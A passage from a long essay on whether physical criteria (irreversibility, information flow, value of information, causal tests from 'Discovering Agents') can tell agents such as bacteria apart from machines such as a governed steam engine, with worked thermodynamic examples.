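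Froese and colleagues apply the criterion to two theories. Rod Swenson holds that systems take whichever available paths produce entropy fastest, given the constraints on them, and that living things are an advanced case. Froese and colleagues answer that if every flow strives toward more entropy, then a Bénard cell has the same goal as a person, and having a goal explains nothing about either. An organism that dissipated its energy as fast as possible would also soon die. Swenson accepts that living things pass up nearby sources of energy for distant ones, but Froese and colleagues find no account of how living things became able to do this.

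Terrence Deacon's "autogen" is a hypothetical chemical system that combines two processes: molecules speed up one another's production, and molecules assemble into a shell. Each process creates the conditions for the other and stops it from running to exhaustion, so a broken autogen tends to re-form. Froese and colleagues credit it with solving the problem of runaway dissipation. But they argue that it fails their criterion, because ordinary chemistry specifies everything it does and calling the result goal-directed changes no prediction. They also point out that an intact autogen does nothing until something breaks it.

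According to irruption theory, an agent's goals show up in the body as extra unpredictability, which the organism amplifies and turns into suitable behaviour. Its proponents speculate that this will speed up entropy production, and say that the brain results of Lynn and colleagues fit this idea well.

The fit is loose because unpredictability and entropy production are different quantities. A series of fair coin tosses is maximally unpredictable, but it looks the same backward, so D is zero. The ring becomes more predictable and more irreversible as its backward jumps become rarer. Froese and colleagues also suggest that irruptions could help a simple organism by slowing its dissipation, so they would have to specify when irruptions should slow dissipation and when they should increase it. And if extra noise indicated a goal, the loose valve would again have one.

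The criterion is reasonable in its weaker form. A theory on which something is goal-directed should imply what we would observe if it weren't, and the scrambling test and the comparison of agents with devices both meet this requirement. The second demand is much more contentious, because it rules out in advance any theory that equates having a goal with having a certain physical organisation, as most of the theories of agency considered so far do. Deacon can reply that a complete chemical explanation of the autogen is an explanation of its goal-directedness, not an alternative to one.

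### Whether an agent could run reversibly

Irreversibility might still be necessary for agency without being sufficient. The best reason to doubt that it is necessary comes from reversible computing. A logically reversible computer uses only operations whose inputs we can always recover from their outputs. An ordinary AND gate isn't reversible, because three different pairs of inputs all give 0.

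A decision can be reversible. Suppose a sensor reading s and an action register a are each 0 or 1, and an operation replaces (s, a) with (s, a + s), where 1 + 1 counts as 0. If a starts at 0, it ends up equal to s, so a controller that follows a acts exactly when the sensor reads 1. Repeating the operation sets a back to 0. Neither step loses information, so thermodynamics sets no minimum on the heat either must give off.

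In 1973, the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to extend this to any computation. The machine keeps a record of its steps, copies out the answer and then runs backward to clear the record. A chess computer could in principle choose its move this way without producing entropy. The answer remains, however, and *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) cautions that resetting the extra stored information complicates the thermodynamic accounting for a complete cycle. In our small controller, for example, if the sensor's reading changes from 1 to 0 before the second operation, that operation leaves a at 1. The controller can no longer undo its decision and has to erase it, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat when the register's content is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

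One could object that a predictable controller doesn't choose. Rovelli (2023), in *The thermodynamic cost of choosing*, counts an outcome as a choice only if it is unpredictable and lasts, which includes coin flips and excludes thermostats. A spinning coin hasn't chosen until it hits the ground and loses its kinetic energy, since otherwise it would keep turning. He concludes that choosing between two options dissipates at least kT ln 2, which agrees with his earlier bound on the number of options. Bennett's analysis of measurement suggests instead that a device with a blank memory can record an unpredictable event without dissipation and has to dissipate energy only when it resets the memory. In either case, the minimum dissipation for one binary choice is far too small to matter to an engine.

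*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* argues that an isolated quantum system, which evolves reversibly, couldn't deliberate as humans and sophisticated AI systems do. Its main reason is that unknown quantum states can't be copied, and an agent would need to copy them to model its world and compare its options. A reversible classical computer can copy its bits freely, as the controller does, so the argument doesn't show that deliberation must dissipate.

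### Why real agents dissipate anyway

Random thermal motion takes an undriven reversible computer backward through its steps as readily as forward. Driving it forward produces entropy, but the amount per step can be made smaller by running more slowly. In the three-state ring, a forward rate of 2 and a backward rate of 1 give one net step forward for every three jumps and produce 0.69 k of entropy per net step. If the forward rate is only 1 per cent higher than the backward rate, the entropy falls to about 0.01 k per net step, but each net step takes about 200 jumps. The entropy per net step can be brought as close to zero as we like if each step is allowed to take long enough. Carnot's ideal engine likewise produces no entropy only because it runs infinitely slowly.

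Precision also costs entropy. Gnesotto and colleagues report a general result for steady processes, the thermodynamic uncertainty relation:

(entropy produced) × (relative error)² ≥ 2k.

Suppose a cell uses the ring as a clock and needs its count of net steps to be accurate to 1 per cent. The ring takes 30,000 seconds to reach this accuracy and produces about 20,800 k of entropy. Any steady process this accurate must produce at least 20,000 k, so the ring is already close to the limit. A faster clock of the same accuracy would save time but not entropy. *Time-cost-error trade-off relation in thermodynamics* (2024) derives a similar limit for operations such as erasing and copying, where reducing the error requires more time or a greater thermodynamic cost, which depends on both entropy production and how fast the transitions occur.

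There is some direct evidence that bacteria face this trade-off. *E. coli* adapts to a steady level of an attractive chemical so that it can respond to the next change. Gnesotto and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers repeatedly added and removed such a chemical while the cells starved, and tracked two of the proteins involved with fluorescent markers. The starving cells adapted more and more slowly but no less accurately. They seem to save energy by giving up speed. A cell can do this only as long as its surroundings don't change faster than it adapts.

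Decision theorists have built similar costs into the idea of a rational choice. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) treats a decision-maker as a machine that changes state when it computes. The decision-maker weighs the expected benefit of an action against the cost of moving away from its initial inclinations. If it starts out equally inclined toward eight options and settles firmly on one, it has moved by 3 bits, and a small gain may not be worth that much computation. In this theory, dissipation limits how well an agent can decide. When the cost is zero, the agent is at its most rational and always picks the best option, as in textbook decision theory.

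Whether irreversibility is strictly necessary depends on the account of agency. For Barandiaran and colleagues it is, because an agent's own processes must keep it from running down, and a system that never runs down has no need of such processes. Kauffman's requirement of a driven work cycle also makes irreversibility necessary. If agency consists in choosing actions that suit a goal, then a sufficiently slow reversible machine could be an agent, although it would be too slow to be of use to an organism that must find food before it starves.

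## Whether information flow separates agents from engines

One possible test for telling agents from engines is whether they run on information or on heat. A hungry bacterium steers by what its receptors detect, while a steam engine turns because hot steam pushes a piston. Physicists have imagined engines that run on information since the nineteenth century and can now build them, so the test works only if these engines differ in kind from the ones that run on heat.

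### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

In 1867, Maxwell imagined his demon, a "neat-fingered being" that sorts fast molecules from slow ones at a small door between two chambers of gas. One chamber grows hot and the other cold, and an engine could run on the temperature difference. The demon seems to lower the total entropy without doing any work, which the second law forbids.

The physicist Leo Szilard proposed a simpler version in 1929, as Saha, Lucero and colleagues (2020) recount in *Maximizing power and velocity of an information engine*:

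1. A single molecule flies about in a box whose walls are at temperature T.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle and finds out which half the molecule is in. That is one bit.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition on the side that lets the molecule lift it.
4. The molecule pushes the partition toward the empty half, drawing heat from the walls as it does so, until it has the whole box to itself again.

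One molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so doubling its volume yields

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 K. Without the bit, the demon would attach the weight to the wrong side half the time and gain nothing on average.

The demon also has to store what it found out. Before it can reuse the memory, it must return it to a blank state, whichever half the molecule was in. The reset merges two possible states into one, so by Landauer's principle it gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat. This takes at least as much work as the demon gained by using the bit.

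Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, extended the second law to cover such devices. The work that a demon can extract from a system at temperature T obeys

W ≤ −ΔF + kT·I,

where ΔF is the change in the system's free energy and I is the information the demon obtains, in nats. Szilard's engine reaches this limit. A demon that mistakes the molecule's side one time in ten has only 0.53 bits, so it gets at most 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ J per cycle on average. The original proof makes several assumptions about the measurement and the feedback, and *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) derives work limits for more general processes. Either way, an information engine appears to break the second law only if we leave the demon's memory out of the accounts.

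### A second law for each part

In a governed steam engine, sensing and acting happen at the same time, so Szilard's separate steps don't apply. Horowitz and Esposito (2014) start from this difficulty in *Thermodynamics with continuous information flow*, and ask how to quantify the information that a governor seems to gather about the engine continuously while feeding it back.

Their method applies to two parts, X and Y, that influence each other but never change state at the same instant. As with the three-state ring, the entropy production of the whole is a sum over pairs of states, and no term in the sum can be negative. Every jump belongs either to X or to Y, so the sum splits into two, and neither of these can be negative either. When X jumps from x′ to x while Y stays at y, the logarithm in the corresponding term is

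ln[w·p(x′,y) / w′·p(x,y)] = ln(w/w′) + ln[p(x′)/p(x)] + ln[p(y|x′)/p(y|x)],

where w is the rate of the jump and w′ the rate of its reverse. Summed over all of X's jumps, the first piece gives the entropy that X passes to its surroundings, and the second gives the change in X's own entropy. The third gives the rate at which X's jumps change its mutual information with Y, with a minus sign. The result is a second law for each part:

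σ_X = dS_X/dt + R_X − İ_X ≥ 0,

σ_Y = dS_Y/dt + R_Y − İ_Y ≥ 0.

Here R is the rate at which a part passes entropy to its surroundings, İ is the information flow due to that part, and k is set to 1. In a steady state the total mutual information is constant, so whatever X adds, Y uses up. If X adds 1,000 bits per second at 300 K, it must give off at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ W of heat. If Y's surroundings are also at 300 K, Y can convert heat from them into work at up to the same rate. An observer who didn't know about X would think Y was breaking the second law.

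Unlike mutual information, which is symmetric, information flow has a direction. Horowitz and Esposito write that splitting the flow between the parts gives it "an agency" that mutual information lacks. The sign of the flow shows which part is building up the correlation, as a sensor does. It doesn't show that the part is an agent in any richer sense, because the derivation relies only on how X and Y jump.

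If we draw a single boundary around both parts, the information terms cancel and the system is an ordinary engine. Horowitz and Esposito illustrate this with two quantum dots, tiny islands that each hold either one electron or none. The upper dot is colder and reacts faster, so its state tracks that of the lower dot, and the coupling between them pumps electrons through the lower dot against a voltage. Heat flowing from hot to cold drives this current when we treat the pair as one system, while the information flow drives it when we consider only the lower dot.

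Kinds of coupling still differ physically. Horowitz and Esposito call the coupling between the two dots energy-dominated when the dots exchange a lot of energy, and information-dominated when they exchange hardly any and the information term is large. The distinction describes how one part drives another, and an engineer can move a device from one regime to the other by adjusting the coupling.

### Heat engines with an information flow inside

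Leighton, Ehrich and Sivak (2023), in *Information Arbitrage in Bipartite Heat Engines*, applied the two-part law to heat engines in which one part always touches something hot and the other always touches something cold. If X is the hot part and Y the cold one, multiplying each second law by its temperature and adding them gives

net power output ≤ k(T_X − T_Y)·İ_Y.

An engine of this type can therefore deliver net work only if İ_Y is positive. The cold part acts as the demon, continually building up correlations that the hot part uses up. An information engine, in turn, needs a temperature difference to deliver net work. When both parts are at the same temperature, the right-hand side is zero, so the engine can't deliver more work than its controller consumes.

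Leighton and colleagues show how this works with an idealised gas whose molecules have a temperature of, say, 600 K for sideways motion and 300 K for up-and-down motion. A wall divides the box into left and right halves. One piston squeezes the gas on the left into the bottom of the box, and another squeezes the gas on the right into the top. This takes 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J of work per molecule, and each molecule's height now indicates which side it is on. The wall then gives way, and the bottom gas expands to the right while the top gas expands to the left. At 600 K this yields 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ J of work per molecule. Someone who could see only the sideways motion would conclude that a demon knew where each molecule was. Yet the cycle is also an ideal heat engine, with the Carnot efficiency of 50 per cent.

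The theorem covers engines that run steadily or in a repeating cycle and have two distinct parts, each in contact with a single heat source or sink. The two parts must not change state at the same moment or, if they move continuously, the random disturbances acting on them must be independent. The theorem applies to engines of any size, so a thermoelectric generator, which produces a current from the temperature difference between two junctions, should qualify. Leighton and colleagues conjecture that the generator's information flow lies in the statistics of the electrons' positions and momenta, and they suggest looking for it in voltage and current fluctuations.

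A textbook steam engine doesn't qualify, because the same steam touches first the hot boiler and then something cold. For such engines, Leighton and colleagues prove a more general result, which replaces the information flow with the rate at which contact with the hot side raises the engine's entropy. They call this rate an "information rate" and note that it isn't always a flow between parts. For the engine that does 100 J of work per cycle between 450 K and 300 K, it must be at least 100/150, or 0.67 J/K per cycle, which is 7 × 10²² bits. In the steam engine, this is the entropy passing from the boiler to the cold side, expressed in bits, and it would be just as large without a governor.

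They also applied the wider result to photosystem II, a protein complex that uses sunlight to split water in plants. From its work output and the temperature of sunlight, they inferred an information flow of at least 7 bits per reaction, or about 2,000 bits per second. A detailed model of the reactions gave 9 bits per reaction. They cite an estimate of 0.03 bits per second for a bacterium steering by chemicals. If agency increased in proportion to this kind of information rate, photosystem II would have tens of thousands of times more agency than the bacterium.

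This also weakens the contrast that Kolchinsky and Wolpert draw between passive structures, which depend on a temperature difference, and systems that stay out of equilibrium because one part measures another. A two-part heat engine does both. Leighton and colleagues give the example of the Brownian gyrator, a particle that random forces jostle more strongly in one direction than in the other. By rescaling one variable and relabelling the forces, they turn its equations into those of a controller that measures a particle and cools it by feedback. The heat and information flows are the same in both descriptions.

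### A bead and a motor protein

Saha and colleagues built an information engine from a glass-like bead a few thousandths of a millimetre across, held in water by a laser beam. Water molecules knock the bead about. Every 20 microseconds the apparatus measures the bead's position and raises the laser trap if the bead has jumped above a threshold. It never lowers the trap. The bead drifts down between jumps but climbs against gravity over time. The team adjusted each upward shift so that moving the trap did no work on the bead, so all the energy the bead gained came from the heat of the water.

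The highest power was 1,066 kT per second, or about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ W. By Sagawa and Ueda's limit, that requires at least 1,500 bits per second. The highest speed was 190 micrometres per second, about ten times that of *E. coli*. The two records required different designs, since small beads climb fastest and larger ones store more energy. More recently, *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (2025) reports a many-particle engine that compressed eight particles in a box made of light, then removed one wall so that they pushed a larger particle along.

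*Performance limits of information engines* (2024) points out that the measuring and information processing happen outside the bead system. So if anything here is an agent, it is the bead together with its laser and electronics. That apparatus follows a fixed rule, "if the bead is high enough, raise the trap", which is the same kind of reflex as a governor's.

A molecular motor has no outside controller. Kinesin is a protein with two heads that carries cargo along filaments inside cells. It advances about 8 nanometres at a time by moving one head while the other holds on, and each step uses one molecule of the fuel ATP, which releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ J. Patrón Castro and Sivak (2026) model such a motor as a pure information engine in *Information-driven stepping in dimeric transport motors*. In their model, the free head moves at random and the fuel never pushes it forward. When the head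 reaches the next site in front, a chemical switch locks it there and frees the other head. The fuel only makes switching more likely in front than behind.

In this model, the information flow is always between the fuel energy going in and the work coming out, when all three are in the same units. At half the load that would stop the motor, half the fuel energy becomes work. This agrees with the efficiencies of 0.4 to 0.6 reported for kinesin and the related motor myosin. The information flow at that load must be between 14 and 28 bits per step.

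These numbers depend on Patrón Castro and Sivak's assumption that the switch transfers no energy to the heads, whereas older models let the fuel change the forces on them. The model reproduces the load at which the motor stalls and the limit on its speed. But in experiments kinesin's speed falls roughly linearly as the load increases, while the model gives a linear fall only near equilibrium. Real kinesin may well mix the two mechanisms. *Energy Conversion, Fluctuation Suppression, and Information Transfer in the Thermodynamic Performance* (2026), which studies the flow between kinesin and its cargo, notes that whether the two-part condition holds depends on which two processes one considers. *Flow of Energy and Information in Molecular Machines* (2024) reports significant information flow in another protein machine, ATP synthase, whose output peaks when the coupling between its halves is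 of intermediate strength.

Calling kinesin an agent would add nothing to the explanation of how it steps. Barzegar and colleagues probably could call it one, since the switch in effect sorts the head's positions into two categories and the result affects the next step. But the same reasoning would make photosystem II an agent, and kinesin also walks along filaments in a dish, with no cell and nothing useful to carry.

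### One bit beside a hundred joules

The table converts several amounts of energy into the number of bits that could supply them at 300 K, counting kT ln 2 per bit.

| | Energy | Equivalent in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle of Szilard's engine | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1 |
| Fuel for one kinesin step | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 28 |
| Output of the bead engine in one second | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1,500 |
| Work of the steam engine in one cycle | 100 J | 3.5 × 10²² |

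For kinesin, the energy needed to take in information is similar in size to the energy from fuel, so careful energy measurements could in principle show what the information contributes. For the steam engine, the energy needed for information is far too small to detect this way. If the governor's balls take in 1,000 bits about the engine's speed in every cycle, this requires at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J. Measuring the engine's 100 J to one part in a billion would still leave an uncertainty of 10⁻⁷ J, and friction in the governor's hinges would hide the difference anyway. The same problem arises with animals. A person who took in a billion bits per second would need at least 3 × 10⁻¹² W for it, out of a total of about 100 W.

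Information can have a large effect even though it requires very little energy. The limit of kT ln 2 applies to the work a bit can extract from heat at a single temperature, but a bit that opens a steam valve, or sends an animal to the right side of a hill, redirects energy that comes from elsewhere. To find out whether a large machine or an animal is steering by information, an experimenter has to interfere with the information, for example by disconnecting the governor and changing the load.

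### Memory that predicts and memory that doesn't

Perhaps agents stand out by which information they keep. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider a system that responds to a randomly changing signal. Its memory, I_mem, is the mutual information between its present state and the present signal. Its predictive power, I_pred, is the mutual information between its present state and the next signal. They prove that the work lost when the signal changes is

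W_lost = kT·(I_mem − I_pred).

"Nostalgia" is the information in a system's memory that does not help to predict what its surroundings will do next. For example, suppose a tiny weathervane sits in a wind that blows from the east or the west and has a one-in-ten chance of reversing each hour. If the vane always points into the wind, it has 1 bit of memory, of which only 0.53 bits help to predict the next hour's wind. The other 0.47 bits are nostalgia. At 300 K, each bit of nostalgia accounts for a loss of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J, so the vane loses at least 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ J per hour, plus whatever it loses as it settles. If the wind were as random as a coin toss, the whole bit would be nostalgia.

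Still and colleagues conclude that a system with memory must be predictive to reach the highest possible efficiency. This links learning to physics and makes evolutionary sense for organisms with limited energy, but it applies to the weathervane as much as to a brain. In *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, Quenneville and Sivak (2018) say that any such driven system can be seen as implicitly modelling its environment's future. Low nostalgia isn't a sign of agency either, because a vane that has rusted in place has no memory and therefore no nostalgia.

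The result also assumes that the system doesn't affect the signal, so it excludes anything that changes what it senses. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, remove this restriction. Their agent and environment take turns, and each one's output becomes the other's input. They define the environment's work capacity as the highest average rate at which any agent could extract work from it. They find that the most efficient agents must balance prediction against forgetting, and that agents with the best possible predictions generally waste energy, so efficiency and prediction are less closely linked when a system can act.

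Their very broad definition of an agent covers anything that has a finite memory and produces outputs that depend only on earlier inputs. The environment meets the same definition, except that the agent moves first. They divide the agent's memory into a fixed part, which they compare to DNA or hardware, and a part that changes with experience. In a governor, the lengths of the arms would be fixed and the height of the balls would change.

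Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, also treat agents as "information heat engines". They describe an agent as cognitive if it processes information about its environment, though in their theory the agent observes but never acts. They also require more than a memoryless response, which excludes a simple switch but, as in Kagan and colleagues' hierarchy, probably doesn't exclude Watt's governor.

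*A Demon That Remembers* (Huang, 2025) comes closer to excluding an engine. In a row of Szilard boxes where the molecule is always on the left, a fixed mechanism can lift the weight every time. If the molecule alternates between left and right, the machine needs a memory of the previous box, but a toggle switch would be enough. For less regular sequences of quantum systems, Huang's agent keeps a belief about the hidden source and revises it after each result. This yields more work than a strategy without memory in some cases and makes no difference in others. A governor has no belief to revise, so it wouldn't qualify. But Huang starts with an agent that has beliefs and calculates how much work it can extract, so a biologist couldn't use the calculation to determine whether a given cell has beliefs.

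### Bits per joule

Another possibility is to measure how efficiently a system learns and acts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures: the number of new bits a system stores about its environment per joule, and its "empowerment" per joule. Empowerment is the most information that a system's actions could carry to its later sensor readings, so a system that can reliably bring about eight distinguishable readings has 3 bits of empowerment.

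At 300 K, Landauer's principle suggests a scale of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule for both measures, and real systems fall far below it. Takahashi and Hayashi, for example, compare two language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger one compresses a billion tokens (word fragments) of test text into 4.5 × 10⁸ fewer bits, but training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ J more, which works out to about 0.1 bits per joule. They warn that results depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A machine given an unlimited supply of blank memory could copy any number of bits using almost no energy, so the accounting has to include the energy needed to blank the memory.

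A governed steam engine scores above zero on both measures. Suppose a mill's load is equally likely to take any of four values during a run, and the governor's balls settle at a different height for each. Once they settle, their height has gained 2 bits of information about the load. If this takes ten cycles at 1,000 J of heat each, the engine's learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ bits per joule. If the valve also has four settings, each producing a speed that moves the balls to a different height, the engine has 2 bits of empowerment.

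Takahashi and Hayashi want to compare the efficiency of machines, and they don't offer either measure as a test of agency. Empowerment would be a poor test because it depends on what the hardware could do under the best choice of actions, regardless of what the controller actually does. If a mechanic disconnected the governor and left the valve loose, the engine's empowerment would still be 2 bits.

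## Whether the information must serve the system itself

Disconnecting a steam engine's governor deprives the mill owner of a steady speed and may also wreck the engine, so the governor's information seems to benefit both the owner and the engine. This makes a governed engine a hard case for physical definitions of agency, because it runs irreversibly, uses information about its load to regulate its speed, and may last longer as a result.

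Requiring that information serve the system itself excludes some machines, such as electric fuses. A fuse protects the wiring by melting when the current is too high. If it responded instead to a current picked at random from those it usually carries, it would melt about as often, but at the wrong moments. The fuse would last just as long on average, but the wiring would be in danger, so the information serves the wiring and not the fuse.

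### Scrambling the governor

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose a mill runs all day under either a light load or a heavy one, with equal probability. The engine has a 0.99 chance of lasting the day if the valve's position matches the load, and a 0.5 chance if it doesn't. A working engine counts as one state and a wrecked one as any of 1,024, so a wreck adds 10 bits of uncertainty.

With the governor connected, the valve always matches the load. To scramble the link, we pick one of the two loads at random and hold the valve all day in the position for that load. The valve then matches the actual load half the time, and the engine's chance of lasting falls to 0.745. The table also includes an engine with a reversed linkage, which always puts the valve in the wrong position.

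| | Link intact | Link scrambled all day | Linkage reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting the day | 0.99 | 0.745 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty over working or wrecked | 0.08 bits | 0.82 bits | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty over the state of a wreck | 0.1 bits | 2.55 bits | 5 bits |
| Total entropy | 0.2 bits | 3.4 bits | 6 bits |
| Value of information | 3.2 bits | – | −2.6 bits |

The governed engine passes with 3.2 bits, more than the hurricane near a coast (2.3 bits) and less than the bird with two caches (4.5 bits).

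Scrambling the link only at the start of the day would have almost no effect, because the governor corrects the valve within seconds. Suppose the day lasts ten hours, the correction takes ten seconds, and a wrong setting is equally dangerous at every moment. A random starting position then raises the chance of a wreck by about 1 in 10,000. The value of information is about 0.0016 bits, a two-thousandth of the earlier figure.

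This is Kolchinsky and Wolpert's distinction between stored and observed semantic information. Using the observed version doesn't unfairly favour the engine, because a bacterium needs it too. A cell that started with a false reading of the sugar around it would take a new reading within seconds and lose very little.

The engine's score depends on how fragile the engine is. If a stronger flywheel raised the chance of surviving a wrong setting from 0.5 to 0.95, the value of information would fall from 3.2 bits to 0.3. The engine would then count as less of an agent, which seems odd because the governor would work exactly as before and the steady speed would be just as useful to the mill owner.

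The score also depends on where we draw the boundary. If the system is the engine without its governor, the governor is part of the environment, and the environment measures the engine and acts on it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a similar case in which a person wears an artificial pancreas that measures blood glucose and delivers insulin. They suggest counting such information separately, because the environment does the measuring and the person benefits. They would also count separately the information that passes between two parts of a system, as in the regulation of body temperature. The governed engine's information could be counted in any of these ways.

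We don't need to settle here whether the governor's arms represent the engine's speed. According to *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, van Gelder argued that the arm angle and the speed aren't even correlated, because one lags behind the other. But a lag needn't remove a correlation, even if it weakens it, and in the example the valve has plenty of time to adjust.

### A simulated bacterium under the same test

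Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, ran a similar test on a simulated bacterium. It lives on a grid of 100 squares with a moving food source. At each step it counts the nutrients on its own square and the squares around it, up to nine. If the count is zero or has fallen since the last step, the bacterium tumbles, moving in a random direction. Otherwise it continues straight. It starves after 20 steps without food.

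Brand and colleagues limited how many nutrients the bacterium could count and measured its survival over 20,000 runs. Limits between four and eight made little difference, but survival fell markedly at three or below. Survival rose roughly linearly with the information the bacterium received when food was scarcest, but extra information stopped helping beyond a certain point when food was more plentiful.

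This is better evidence than a single score, because it shows how much sensing the bacterium can lose before its survival suffers. But the simulated bacterium has only a position, a weight that falls with time, and a fixed rule for moving. It has no membrane or enzymes, and like the governed engine, it doesn't build or repair itself. The test measures how the information affects survival, so it can't distinguish a cell from a program that imitates one.

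### Accepting the engine as a minimal agent

One could accept the governed engine as a very limited agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows this, since it treats agency as a matter of degree. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) does too, and uses a thermostat as the simplest case because it turns the present temperature directly into an action. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat.

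This is coherent, but a useful scale has to put systems in a sensible order. Ranking them by the value of information puts a flimsy engine above a sturdy one, and a governed engine above a bird whose caches are all full. MacDermott and colleagues take a more promising approach by listing several dimensions of agency, including how many options a system has, how much its actions affect, how quickly and how well it adapts, and how consistently it pursues a goal. A governor can only move a valve, so it would score low on the number of options.

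Their dimensions don't combine into a single ranking, however. For example, the Go program AlphaGo pursues its goal more consistently than a human does but has far fewer options. Self-preservation is only one of many dimensions, so a system could score well on the others without using its information to survive. Adopting this scale therefore means largely giving up the idea that the information must serve the system.

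### Requiring self-maintenance

Barandiaran and colleagues would not count the engine as an agent because it doesn't produce or repair the parts it depends on. Under the scrambling test, a wreck counts as bad for the engine, but in their view it is bad only for the owner.

This response gives the right result for engines and cells, but it excludes many other systems. A warehouse robot, for example, drives to a charger when its battery runs low. If we scrambled its battery gauge, it would often stop in the middle of an aisle, so that information keeps it running. But a factory makes all its parts, and a technician replaces them. Software has even less to do with its own upkeep. MacDermott and colleagues point out that satellite navigation systems and programs that recommend content are somewhat goal-directed but show no drive to preserve themselves.

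Someone who wants a theory of life can accept those exclusions and call the robot a tool, but someone who wants to predict what a system will do will find them harder to accept. A chess program will take your queen if that helps it win, whether or not it can repair its own computer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow that robots could in principle be "autonomous agents", so they don't restrict the term to things that rebuild themselves.

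"Serving the system" is also ambiguous, since it can mean helping the system survive or helping it achieve its ends. A worker honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, so the information that prompts the sting serves the hive much as a fuse's response serves the wiring. It would be strange to conclude that the bee isn't an agent. The requirement can reasonably apply to the bee as a whole, which also feeds itself and repairs its body, rather than to each thing it does. But then a system can be an agent while using some of its information entirely for something else's benefit. The governor's benefit to the mill owner therefore isn't what disqualifies the steam engine as an agent.

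### Requiring that effects matter

Another criterion is whether a system acts *because of* what its actions achieve, regardless of whether they help it survive. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, gives an experimental test for this. The experimenter changes the effects of the system's actions and checks whether the system changes its policy, the rule that connects what it observes to what it does.

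Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now suppose the cheese is usually on the left, or the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. A mouse that learns of either change will start choosing left. If both change at once, it should go on choosing right.

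The procedure works as follows:

1. List the variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism*, which determines how it depends on the others. The mouse's policy is the mechanism behind its choice.
2. Change one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and see whether the policy responds. The change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it.
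3. Cut the choice off from its effects. If the policy still responds to where the cheese is, it is responding for some other reason, and the choice isn't a decision aimed at the cheese.
4. Cut each possible goal off from whatever it leads to. If the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so position was only a means. The cheese matters to it for its own sake.

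This demanding test excludes systems that do the best thing only by accident, like the rock in the pipe. Kenton and colleagues use this point to criticize Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, which relies only on what a system actually does.

*Discovering Agents* also proves that the procedure finds the correct decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally whatever the circumstances, which few animals do. Another is that only decisions respond to changes in the way described, so the proof assumes, rather than shows, that everything that responds this way is an agent. In the discussion under the authors' forum post on the paper, one of them said that the experiment is valuable mainly because being able to run it in principle makes the concept clearer, not because it can list all the agents in a real environment.

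### Agency inherited from a designer

The governed engine fails this test because its governor still responds to speed in the same way after someone reverses its linkage. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room got cold.

But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Likewise, they count the training process of an AI system as an agent, but generally not the trained program, because its policy no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

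A commenter on the forum post asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant that decides to fight has some representation of wanting to save its queen. One author replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The author said the same of the ant, then suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't merely inherit agency. Humans would belong to it because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't.

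The idea of inheritance explains why a governor looks purposeful, but makes it hard to say where the agent is, because Watt and his governor hardly form a single system. The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer with three variables: the blueprint, the thermometer itself and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, it labels the thermometer as the decision. By the same reasoning, leaving Watt's drawings out of a model of the governor would make the governor's construction look like a decision aimed at steady speed.

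Inheritance also suggests a way to determine whom the information serves. Natural selection kept the bacterium's response to sugar because it helped the cells that had it, whereas mill owners kept the governor because it helped the owners. This is probably the clearest difference between the two cases, and it fits the views of philosophers who ground meaning in evolutionary history. But it can't be the whole answer, because shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd sheep for the shepherds' benefit, and a sheepdog is plainly an agent.

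### Whether a bacterium does better

If we count the evolution that produced the bacterium and the engineers who designed the governor, both inherit their agency. Comparing a single cell with a single engine is more interesting.

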